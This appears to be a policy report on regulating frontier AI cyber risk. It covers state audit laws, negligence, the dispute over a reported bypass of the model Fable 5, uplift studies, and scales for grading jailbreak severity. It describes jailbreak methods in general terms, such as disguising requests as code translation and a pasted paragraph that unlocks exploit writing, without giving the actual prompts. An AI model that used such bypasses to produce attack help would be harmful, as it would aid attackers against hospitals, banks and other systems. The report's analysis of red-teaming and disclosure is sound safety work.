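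The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

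The auditor can see unredacted versions of what the company publishes under the law, and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. That could well include documents like OpenAI's internal Safeguards Report. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the audits as part of a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their processes work as intended.

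The audit still covers only "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which means the duties to publish and follow a framework, report on new models and avoid misleading statements. Suppose a framework promises outside red-teaming before each release, and allows release only if the company's leaders conclude that the risk is low. The auditor can check that the red-teaming took place, that the leaders saw the results, and that somebody had the authority to stop the release. If the leaders saw alarming results and called the risk low anyway, the auditor could describe that decision and recommend a better process, but the law sets no limit on risk that the auditor could use to overrule them.

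Yearly audits are also infrequent compared with how fast models improve. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow almost sixfold between audits.

California has chosen voluntary audits instead. SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, has a state agency set the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", expert auditors of AI risk. The bill expressly does not require any developer to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the arrangement a "voluntary flexible framework" (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

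### What each law can find

| Law | Publish a framework | Follow it | Reach an acceptable level of risk | Submit to audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Summary, where necessary | Yes, for signatories | Yes, by criteria the company specifies and the Commission can challenge | No yearly audit, but the Commission can evaluate the model |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
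| California SB 813 | No | No | No | Voluntary |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Yes, in detail | Yes | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | Yes, from 2028 | No | Yes, every year from 2028 |

Only the EU rules could lead to a finding that safeguards are inadequate in themselves. In the three states, an attorney general can act if a company does not follow its framework, misleads the public or fails to make a required filing. In Illinois, the attorney general can also act if the company skips the audit.

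Finding that a company broke a promise can come close to finding its safeguards inadequate, if the promise is specific enough. If a company commits in its framework to blocking all help with ransomware and testers easily obtain some, the safeguard has failed by the company's own standard, though the company decides whether to make such a commitment.

The state laws also work too slowly to replace an emergency order. Their main sanction is a civil penalty that an attorney general seeks in court, and $1 million is a small sum for a company that earns billions. The Commission can have a model withdrawn, but it would have to build a case first. None of these laws sets out a procedure for the situation on 12 June, when officials in Washington had a new report of a bypass and hours to decide.

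### Liability and reasonable care

Courts can also judge safeguards, but only after someone has suffered harm. The state laws do not let victims sue under them, but they leave other legal duties in place. A hospital that lost data in an AI-assisted attack would therefore probably sue the developer for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care.

Reasonable care is the care that a sensible person in the same position would take. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose and sank. In its usual modern reading, a party is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

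B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the amount by which it would lower the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose a stricter classifier would cost $2 million a year, including the time legitimate users lose to mistaken blocks. If it lowered the yearly chance of a $1 billion attack by one percentage point, it would prevent an expected loss of $10 million a year, and a developer that left it out would look careless. If it lowered the chance by only a tenth of a point, it would prevent an expected loss of $1 million, and leaving it out would be reasonable. Unlike the state laws, this test can include the harm that safeguards do to defenders.

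Nobody knows P with much confidence, so a court would probably look at the developer's conduct. It might ask whether the company tested its safeguards before release, fixed known bypasses promptly, watched for misuse, and did what comparable developers do. Matching competitors would help but might not be enough, since courts can find a whole industry careless. California's SB 813 gives developers some reason to pay for a voluntary audit, because an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

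Victims who sued a developer would face serious obstacles. They would have to show that the developer owed them a duty and that its model contributed to the attack, even though the attacker might have succeeded with another tool. The developer would also argue that the attacker was to blame, and New York's law expressly preserves its right to argue this. The developer would hold much of the evidence, and records that Anthropic keeps for 30 days might be gone before a victim learned which model the attacker had used.

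State officials can also bring cases. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of incidents involving the company and its models, ITWeb reports. He said developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to ensure that their models "do not perpetrate or enable cyber attacks", in testing or in use, and that those who fail "can and should be held legally accountable".

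"Perpetrate" covers attacks by models acting on their own, and "enable" covers attacks by people who misuse them. A court would more likely ask whether the company had taken reasonable precautions than impose a literal duty never to enable an attack, which would be as unworkable as a rule that any bypass justifies suspending a model. But Bonta was making a public statement, and the subpoena only begins an inquiry, so a developer can't learn from either which precautions would satisfy him.

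### The White House accord

The federal government has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court.

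Like the Illinois law, the accord relies on an outside auditor. It could bring audits sooner, since Illinois does not require them until 2028. But a company that signed the accord and ignored an unfavourable audit would face only embarrassment, unless it had also broken a law.

Congress had not passed a comparable law by early October 2026. Bonta and more than 20 other state attorneys general have urged it to regulate large AI models, while Trump has rejected what he calls "overly burdensome regulation". A federal law could override the state laws, and SB 53 already provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. Illinois would let companies follow suitable federal rules instead of its own, but only if those rules also required equally strict independent audits.

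### Whether legislation has come too early

The main objection to all these laws is that they fix a standard before the science exists. There is no agreed way to measure a safeguard's strength. If a legislature chose a test now, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses, the test could reward developers for blocking defenders and become useless when attackers changed their methods.

Supporters can reply that the laws contain almost no technical tests and leave the detail to others. The EU relies on its Code and on a "state of the art" that advances with the field. The states require companies to describe how their frameworks incorporate national, international and industry standards. Illinois auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". SB 813 requires California to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing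 companies, and to review its criteria regularly. Waiting also has a drawback, because officials still have to respond to bypasses in the meantime, as Lutnick did in June.

This reply answers the objection about tests, but it assumes there is a standard for safeguards that codes and auditors can apply. General auditing standards cover how to gather evidence and avoid conflicts of interest, but not how many days of expert attack a classifier should withstand. To decide that, an auditor would have to rely on industry practice, which comes largely from the companies under audit.

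The states did fix one technical judgement in law, by counting a cyberattack towards catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. California's Department of Technology has to recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, but its review covers only which models and developers fall under the law, not the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's new office and the Illinois agency can recommend changes to any part of their laws, and their first reports are due in 2028 and 2029.

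## Whether a bypass counts if other tools can do the same

None of these laws would have settled the initial disagreement between Anthropic and the White House in June over what to compare a bypass with. Anthropic measures a bypass by how much more it lets someone do than other available tools would. Officials treated the failure of the safeguards as the finding, and if that failure is enough to justify action, what other models can do hardly matters.

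Anthropic applied the same test to the jailbreak that an AI researcher claimed in June. According to SecurityWeek, the company said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives the lowest rating to a bypass that provides no uplift, however many tasks it works on.

### What Anthropic's replication found

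After the suspension, Anthropic tested less capable models on the tasks from Amazon's report. Anthropic says that many of these models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic also tested whether eight models could reproduce Fable 5's one exploit demonstration, and all of them did, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and older model.

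If this is right, Fable 5 gave an attacker no uplift in the cases Amazon tried. The Haiku 4.5 result is especially reassuring because Haiku 4.5 is much less capable than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 can sometimes take over a simulated corporate network by itself, so an output could still be harmful even if GPT-5.5 can produce it too.

Anthropic ran this test itself and had a large commercial interest in the answer. It says it reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, but neither appears to have published a replication. Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who read Amazon's report, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report".

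Anthropic's announcement does not specify the prompts, the number of attempts, or whether the other models had their safeguards on. If Haiku 4.5 wrote the exploit code with its normal safeguards on, any customer could have obtained the same code. If Anthropic had switched them off, an attacker would have needed to bypass them first.

The tasks were also poorly suited to comparing models. The models' training data may have included descriptions of the publicly catalogued flaws in Amazon's test code, and the flaws that Amazon's researchers planted may be easy to spot. A test that every model passes cannot show which is the strongest, so the replication provides little evidence of what Amazon's technique would have produced on a harder target.

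### Why the set-up of a comparison matters

Security companies had already argued in April over whether cheaper models could match Claude Mythos Preview. Their tests show how much such comparisons depend on what testers tell the models.

Anthropic showcased several flaws that Mythos Preview found, including a 17-year-old one in the FreeBSD operating system that gives an intruder full control of a machine. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, a post for the security company AISLE, Fort isolated the function that contained this flaw, explained its context, and asked eight small or cheap models to check it. All eight found the flaw. The smallest model uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process).

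Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) made the task harder by giving five models the whole file. GPT-5.4 named the right function and explained part of the flaw in 2 of 8 attempts with the whole file, and in all 8 attempts when it saw the function alone. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 0 of 8 to 8 of 8, although in 7 of its whole-file attempts it had reached the right function after first naming a wrong one.

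A reader pointed out another weakness in Fort's test. When Fort gave the models the repaired version of the function, most still reported a flaw. Only one of the six was right every time on both versions. A model that labels all code vulnerable will "find" every known flaw, but an attacker who uses it has to work out which of its warnings are real.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people cited Fort's test as proof of far more than he had claimed. Fort did say he had not shown that open models could find and exploit the flaw from start to finish. AISLE later went some way towards showing that they could find it. In AISLE's *System Over Model*, small models repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw without being told where to look, because a scanning program directed their search. AISLE has an interest in this result because it sells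 such systems, but it is right that attackers can build tools around a weak model, and a fair baseline includes those tools.

The models differed more clearly in exploiting the flaw than in finding it. The attack code that Mythos Preview needed was over 1,000 bytes long, but the flaw let it send only about 304 bytes at a time, so it divided the code among 15 requests. When Fort described this problem to the other models, none proposed that solution. Several suggested others, which he did not test. A bypass can therefore help an attacker a lot in exploiting a flaw even if it doesn't help in finding it.

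### The experiment that would settle it

Zvi proposed a test that could show whether Fable 5 with Amazon's technique can do more than GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8. The test uses valuable real-world code with an unpatched vulnerability that Mythos found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not exploit. Some testers attack the code using Fable 5 and Amazon's technique, while others use GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8. None of the testers knows in advance where the vulnerability is.

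If the testers with Fable 5 succeed and the others fail, the technique gives real uplift and the government was right to worry. If all of them fail, the technique probably does not unlock the abilities that make Mythos dangerous. The officials' best argument is that a broken safeguard is alarming because nobody knows what else can get past it. The test would address this too, because the testers would try to get something dangerous past it.

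One success would prove a lot, but failures prove something only if there are many. Suppose the technique works on a hard target once in ten attempts. Ten independent attempts would all fail about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and 30 would all fail about 4% of the time. The testers would also need several targets, and they would have to work on isolated copies of the software and report the flaws to its maintainers.

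They would also have to record which model gave each answer, because Fable 5 can pass a blocked request to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 answered the ones that Fable 5 refused. The score was 55.56% when Vals AI counted the refusals as failures.

Nobody appears to have published the experiment as of early October 2026. Semgrep came closest, since it used real flaws that Mythos had found, but it tested neither Fable 5 nor a bypass. ExploitBench, the set of browser-engine flaws on which Anthropic ran Fable 5 before launch, could supply some suitable targets because the strongest models still fail on about half of the set. But it gives the model the flaw at the start, so it would test the model's ability to exploit flaws but not its ability to find them.

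### Trials with human attackers

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of uplift that the research organization RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. In the trial, 157 participants of different skill levels attempted three complete attacks on practice systems. Only half of them could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

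The trial found little uplift. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion rates by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. On the harder attacks, almost everyone failed with or without AI. Novices who finished an attack did so 2.2 times faster with AI. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, so they could be due to chance. Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, which slowed them down, so the trial measured the combined effect of the models and their safeguards.

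RAND published these results on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later it published a second study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), that made them look out of date. The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers put no real cyber knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process hung. The human participants in the first study had eight hours and the chatbots available in August 2025.

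This second study had no control group, so it doesn't measure uplift, but it shows how quickly a test can stop being useful. If public models already solve every challenge in a set, bypassing a much stronger model's safeguards will seem to add nothing. Sperisen and colleagues recommend harder tests in which defenders can detect the attack and respond.

The answer also depends on who the attacker is. The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not in a three-day hacking competition. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), experienced teams gained a lot from AI, but less-skilled teams did worse with it. RAND's trial instead found larger gains for novices. RAND's design is more reliable because it assigned people at random, whereas the competition teams presumably chose whether to use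 AI. Neither result is strong enough to justify testing a bypass only on novices or only on experts.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows why the date of an assessment matters. Log4Shell was a flaw in a logging component used by many Java programs, and it let an outsider take over a server by getting it to log a line of text. Anthropic rates a jailbreak that gets a model to find the flaw as serious in December 2021, but gives the same jailbreak the lowest rating today, explaining that "the level changes because the baseline moved". Unpatched systems are still vulnerable, but the model no longer adds to the danger.

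The example is convincing partly because, after 2021, attackers got other ways to find the flaw and defenders got scanners and patches. Anthropic's measure of uplift counts only the change for attackers. Suppose a rival releases a model next month that can find a whole class of unknown flaws in hospital software. A jailbreak that gets Fable 5 to find the same flaws would lose most of its uplift that day, before any hospital had patched anything. The rating would fall as it did for Log4Shell, even though the hospitals would be in more danger.

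Anthropic usually replies that Fable 5 should then help defenders find those flaws too. That is a good reason to change what the model is allowed to do, but it does not make the flaws less dangerous, and officials who read the lower rating might think they are.

### Open-weight models as the baseline

The rival model matters most when anyone can download it, because its developer cannot monitor its users, ban them or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months, based on five attempts at each of 70 separate cyber tasks and ten runs at the simulated corporate network. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from June, did about as well on the separate tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous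 November. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The safeguards on these models did little to slow the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. In a Financial Times test, open models lost their guardrails within 10 minutes, though that alone does not show how well they could hack afterwards.

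If the lag stayed the same, open-weight models would match the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warns against such projections because its results do not show whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. Open-weight models are improving unevenly. The next one, Kimi K3, was much better than GLM-5.2 at attacking the simulated network but still could not write the most serious kind of browser exploit, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), released on 23 July.

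| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in the simulated network attack (out of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench average score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench flaws for which the model got full control of the target (out of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

The US models had their safeguards disabled for these tests. This was unnecessary for Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

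So the baseline differs between cyber tasks. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. In early April, only Mythos Preview had completed it. A bypass that let Fable 5 attack a small, weakly defended network would therefore help an attacker less now than in the spring. But a bypass that let it write full browser exploits would still give an attacker a capability that no open-weight model in these tests had.

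Safeguards on one company's model may also make the baseline rise more slowly. The US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on Fable 5's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 is good at general tasks but weak at exploits, since Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked answers about exploits. This is speculation based on an unproven accusation. If it is true, a bypass could do harm even when it gives its first user nothing new, because a competitor could use it to collect blocked answers and train an open-weight model on them.

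### The case for comparison, and how it can go wrong

The best argument for comparing a bypass with what other tools can already do is that ignoring those tools leads to pointless bans. If eight other models write the same exploit code, taking away Fable 5 delays an attacker by a few minutes and deprives defenders of a tool they use for much else. A standard that ignored other tools would also treat a bypass that reveals a textbook exercise the same as one that reveals an unknown flaw in a bank's software.

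But checking only whether another model *can* do a task misses differences in speed, scale and ease. Kimi K3 and the best US models can all complete the simulated network attack, but Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts and the best US model in seven of ten. That difference matters to an attacker with a hundred targets. A lower price can offset a lower success rate. AISI estimated that a full attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could afford about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for every one with Opus, though more attempts don't help with a step the model can't do.

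Anthropic's draft framework partly allows for this, since it gives a high score to a jailbreak that significantly speeds up experts. It also lowers the score if an expert has to sort good outputs from bad ones. In the replication it published, Anthropic reported only whether each model could produce the same result, not how long each model took or how often it failed.

A more serious problem is that each release can be used to justify the next. Suppose a developer considers a model's uplift significant if it raises a novice's chance of completing an attack by ten percentage points over what existing tools allow. Over two years, companies release ten models, and each adds four points to what the previous one offered. No release reaches the threshold, but together they raise the novice's chance by 40 points. Developers also help set the baseline they are judged against. For example, five of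 the eight models in Anthropic's test of the exploit demonstration were its own.

A fixed baseline, such as the tools that existed before capable AI models, would show all 40 points. The laws in California, New York and Illinois partly do this, because they leave rival models out of the comparison. But a fixed baseline doesn't help much in deciding whether to withdraw a particular model, because it would probably now count against even small models like Haiku 4.5.

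The right baseline depends on what the decision can change. Lutnick's order affected one company, so the relevant comparison was with what attackers would still have without Fable 5, and Anthropic's replication was directly relevant to that. A rule for all developers could slow the rise of the baseline, so legislators have good reason to look at the total increase. But they could not lower a baseline set by open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

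## How serious a bypass must be before a model is withdrawn

If Anthropic and the White House had agreed on a baseline in June, they would still have had to decide how much a bypass must add to it before a model is withdrawn. Withdrawing a model for any addition at all would be unworkable, because every capable model probably has some jailbreak. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt, according to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* in Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security practitioners. A developer can build only a limited number of defences against the endless ways people can phrase the same request.

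The proof shows that a successful prompt always exists, but not how hard it is to find. The difficulty varies widely. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), testers ran the same attacks against four frontier models and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest and none in the two strongest. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that testers spent more than 1,700 hours red-teaming one of Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak, although they did find narrower ones. A usable standard therefore has to grade jailbreaks and set a response for each grade.

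### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, just after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of such a grading system, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It was developing the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what the jailbreak gives an attacker, and ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how quickly it could become a real-world problem.

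| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | The technique works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt is enough, on the first or second try |
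| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain is about expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization is about expertise in using language models. A jailbreak that took an AI specialist weeks of careful prompting but produced an exploit that a professional hacker could not have written would score high for gain and low for ease.

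The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If each were five times as serious, for example, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise, the calculated level is a minimum, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it if, for example, the developer cannot fix the jailbreak soon or the jailbreak combines with other unfixed ones into something worse.

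Two hypothetical findings illustrate this. In the first, a user finds that Fable 5 will point out one common kind of flaw in an online shop's code if asked to translate the code into a newer programming language. Free scanners also detect it. In the second, a security firm finds a paragraph that, when pasted before any request, gets the model to write working exploits, build malware or plan a route through a company's network. The firm has told only Anthropic.

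| Axis | Translation trick | Pasted paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because free scanners find the same flaw | 4, the maximum, because even experts work much faster |
| Breadth | Not scored | High, because it works for several kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | High, because anyone can paste it in |
| Discoverability | Not scored | 0 while the firm keeps it secret, full marks once it is public |
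| Level | CJS-0 | Depends on the total |

The translation trick would stay at CJS-0 even if thousands of people used it. The pasted paragraph's level depends on a table that converts total scores into levels. Text copies of Anthropic's post omit this table, so this report does not give the cut-offs. If the paragraph were public, it would score at or near the top on every axis and would presumably be CJS-4.

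Amazon's finding would be CJS-0 if Anthropic's replication was right. On this scale, the dispute would be about something testers can measure rather than whether "fix this code" counts as a jailbreak.

### What carries over from software flaws

Anthropic's precedent is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the security industry uses to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The draft uses the same five labels. In CVSS, a score of 9.0 or more is critical and 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and many companies set their repair deadlines by these bands, according to CloudSEK's *What is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)?*

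The shared vocabulary of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) should also work well for bypasses of AI safeguards. A supplier told that a flaw is "critical" knows to drop other work, without first arguing about what the word means. People who use CVSS also expect that there will always be more flaws, so they don't treat the discovery of one as proof that a product should never have been sold.

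Fixing a jailbreak is less certain than fixing a software flaw. Correcting a faulty line of code removes the flaw, but a retrained classifier, like the one Anthropic built after Amazon's report, only makes a technique less likely to work. Jailbreak fixes are easier to deploy, though, because the developer of a hosted model can update its safeguards for every customer at once, while a software patch protects only the people who install it.

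CJS levels can also go out of date in a way that CVSS base scores don't. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0*, the specification from the association that maintains CVSS, bases this score on a flaw's permanent qualities, so it stays the same across time and users. The specification treats the threat a flaw poses at a given time separately. A jailbreak's capability gain isn't permanent, because it falls whenever rival tools catch up, as in Anthropic's Log4Shell example. The jailbreak's discoverability also changes as people hear about it. A CJS level therefore needs a date, and assessors have to check it again when a major new model comes out.

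A rule to withdraw every model with a CJS-4 jailbreak could repeat the mistake of tying responses to CVSS scores. For years, US government agencies had to repair flaws by deadlines based on those scores. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has since replaced this rule with a decision framework, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. A CVSS base score does not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw, whether the affected system is exposed, or whether an attack can be automated. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. Companies still misuse the scoring rules after 20 years, according to Kaspersky's *All about CVSS*.

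Security teams now have a second measure, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, teams using it can achieve the same risk coverage as with a CVSS-based approach for an eighth of the repair work. The system relies on several companies' data about real attacks. Much of the comparable data on jailbreaks would be in developers' own monitoring records, so an outsider could not easily build an equivalent system.

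Resilient Cyber also proposes that a jailbreak's score reflect what the model has access to, since a jailbroken customer-service chatbot is less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that controls a company's servers. Access matters to a company worried about outsiders turning its own AI system against it. It matters less for the misuse of Fable 5, because a criminal with an account chooses the targets and supplies the tools, so Anthropic cannot know in advance what the model will be connected to.

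### Adding up the scores

The scores on each axis are ranks. A 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, and a point for breadth may not equal a point for capability gain. Adding the scores can put very different jailbreaks on the same level.

A jailbreak that scores 1 for capability gain and 2 on each of the other three axes totals 7, as does one that scores 4 for capability gain and 1 on each of the others. The first gives a little help with many routine tasks and is fairly easy to find and use. The second could help an expert do severe damage, but takes more work. An intelligence agency would want only the second, yet both get the same level unless an assessor raises one.

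There is a reasonable defence of adding the scores. If each point on any axis tripled the expected harm, a jailbreak with scores a, b, c and d would cause harm in proportion to

3ᵃ × 3ᵇ × 3ᶜ × 3ᵈ = 3ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁺ᶜ⁺ᵈ

and the total would be exactly the right measure. Anthropic calls its levels "logarithmic in spirit", which fits this reading. But the defence works only if a point multiplies the harm by about the same amount on every axis, and Anthropic gives no evidence that it does. Publishing a secret technique could multiply the number of people using it by thousands, while extending it from one kind of flaw to two might only double the harm.

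Discoverability is the least reliable score because it can change overnight. If an employee of the security firm posted the pasted paragraph online, its score would jump from zero to the maximum, even though the model had not changed. A low score for a confidential technique is also justified only if nobody else will find it. In June, according to CNAS, officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5. If these were separate discoveries, keeping Amazon's technique confidential offered little protection.

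SecurityBrief UK describes a middle score for techniques that take a standard red-teaming effort to find. This score helps if assessors use it for secret techniques that others could easily rediscover. CVSS is more cautious, because its scoring defaults to the worst case when a company has no information about the current threat from a flaw. Jailbreak assessors could similarly also record the level a confidential technique would have if it became public the next day.

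### Who does the scoring

Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes Anthropic as "not-so-quietly bidding" to write rules for the whole industry. Techzine agreed with Anthropic that the June bypass was minor at most, though it admitted knowing few of the specifics. But within three weeks of the suspension, Anthropic published its own scale, which would probably give its most damaging incident the lowest rating.

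The rule against lowering a level offers some protection, since a developer cannot calculate a CJS-3 and then reduce it to a CJS-1. But the developer can still give low scores on the axes to begin with. The capability gain score is especially important because a zero on that axis ends the assessment. The draft also leaves unclear whether an assessor can raise a finding whose assessment ended at zero, for example because it becomes dangerous when combined with another jailbreak.

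The newsletter Resilient Cyber compares the arrangement to software vendors maintaining their own vulnerability scores, and would prefer an independent body to run the scale. Its first choice is OWASP, a security organization that is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, so he is not neutral either. Other founding members come from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the NSA. If OWASP ran the scale, developers would still be involved, but they would have to persuade people who do not sell models.

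### Other scales

Bug bounty programmes needed a way to rank jailbreaks before Anthropic proposed one. 0DIN, which pays researchers for AI vulnerabilities, uses a score from 0 to 10 to sort hundreds of submissions a month, according to Thal's *JEF Framework Expansion* (2026). 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* explains that the score depends on how many models and vendors a technique affects, how many subjects it works for, and how dangerous the results are. For some subjects, software measures how much prohibited content the model gave away. An answer about weaponizing anthrax, for instance, has to reach 70% to qualify for a bounty.

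0DIN's published criteria do not include whether the answer is available elsewhere, so a jailbreak that extracts well-known information could score highly. That may be acceptable for deciding whom to pay, but it would be a poor basis for withdrawing a model. Unlike Anthropic's draft, the score does include whether a technique also works on other companies' models. If it does, suspending one model will achieve little, because attackers can use the same technique on another.

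In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari notes in *Explained* that the Forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The proposal therefore comes from a broader group of companies than Anthropic's draft. Tom's Hardware, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, calls the two documents "strikingly similar" but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the Forum's.

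The Forum's four axes are nearly the same as Anthropic's, and each is scored from 0 to 3. A jailbreak gets 3 for scope if it works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without being redesigned, and 3 for ease of deployment if a novice can use it to automate an attack. It gets 0 for ease of discovery if finding it takes a large computing budget, special infrastructure or privileged access.

The main change is that capability gain sets a minimum and a maximum for the overall rating. This should help with the two hypothetical jailbreaks that both total 7, since a jailbreak that gives minor help could no longer get a high rating just by being popular, and one that gives severe help could no longer get a low rating just by being hard to find. The highest score for capability gain is also easier to test. It applies when a jailbreak leaves the model about as capable of attacks as it would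 be without safeguards, which a developer can measure by running the jailbroken model and a version without safeguards on the same tasks.

The baseline for scoring a jailbreak includes what attackers can buy on the black market. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic. Criminals already sell this service, so the jailbreak earns points only if the resulting attack is better than one an attacker could buy. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and leaves such cases to a platform's usual policies and ordinary security ratings.

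The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime. The largest developers therefore had a shared draft at the end of 2026 but no standard in force. The US administration does not appear to have endorsed either scale.

### From a grade to a response

Anthropic has promised to monitor its main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports. For the most severe jailbreaks, it will start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

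Anthropic's example of the most severe kind of jailbreak is one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. None of the four axes measures whether anyone is using a jailbreak, so the scores alone could not identify this case. This is only an example, and Anthropic may well act sooner. But if it waited for active use, its response would come too late for the first victims.

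A monitoring team also depends on people reporting the jailbreaks they find. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, to collect cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, calls this a big change and notes that ChatGPT's bug bounty still excluded jailbreaks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that outside researchers still lack effective ways to report jailbreaks. It also says that Russian cybercriminals have already used them, and that a universal jailbreak got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. A developer that makes reporting difficult may learn about such a technique only after an attack.

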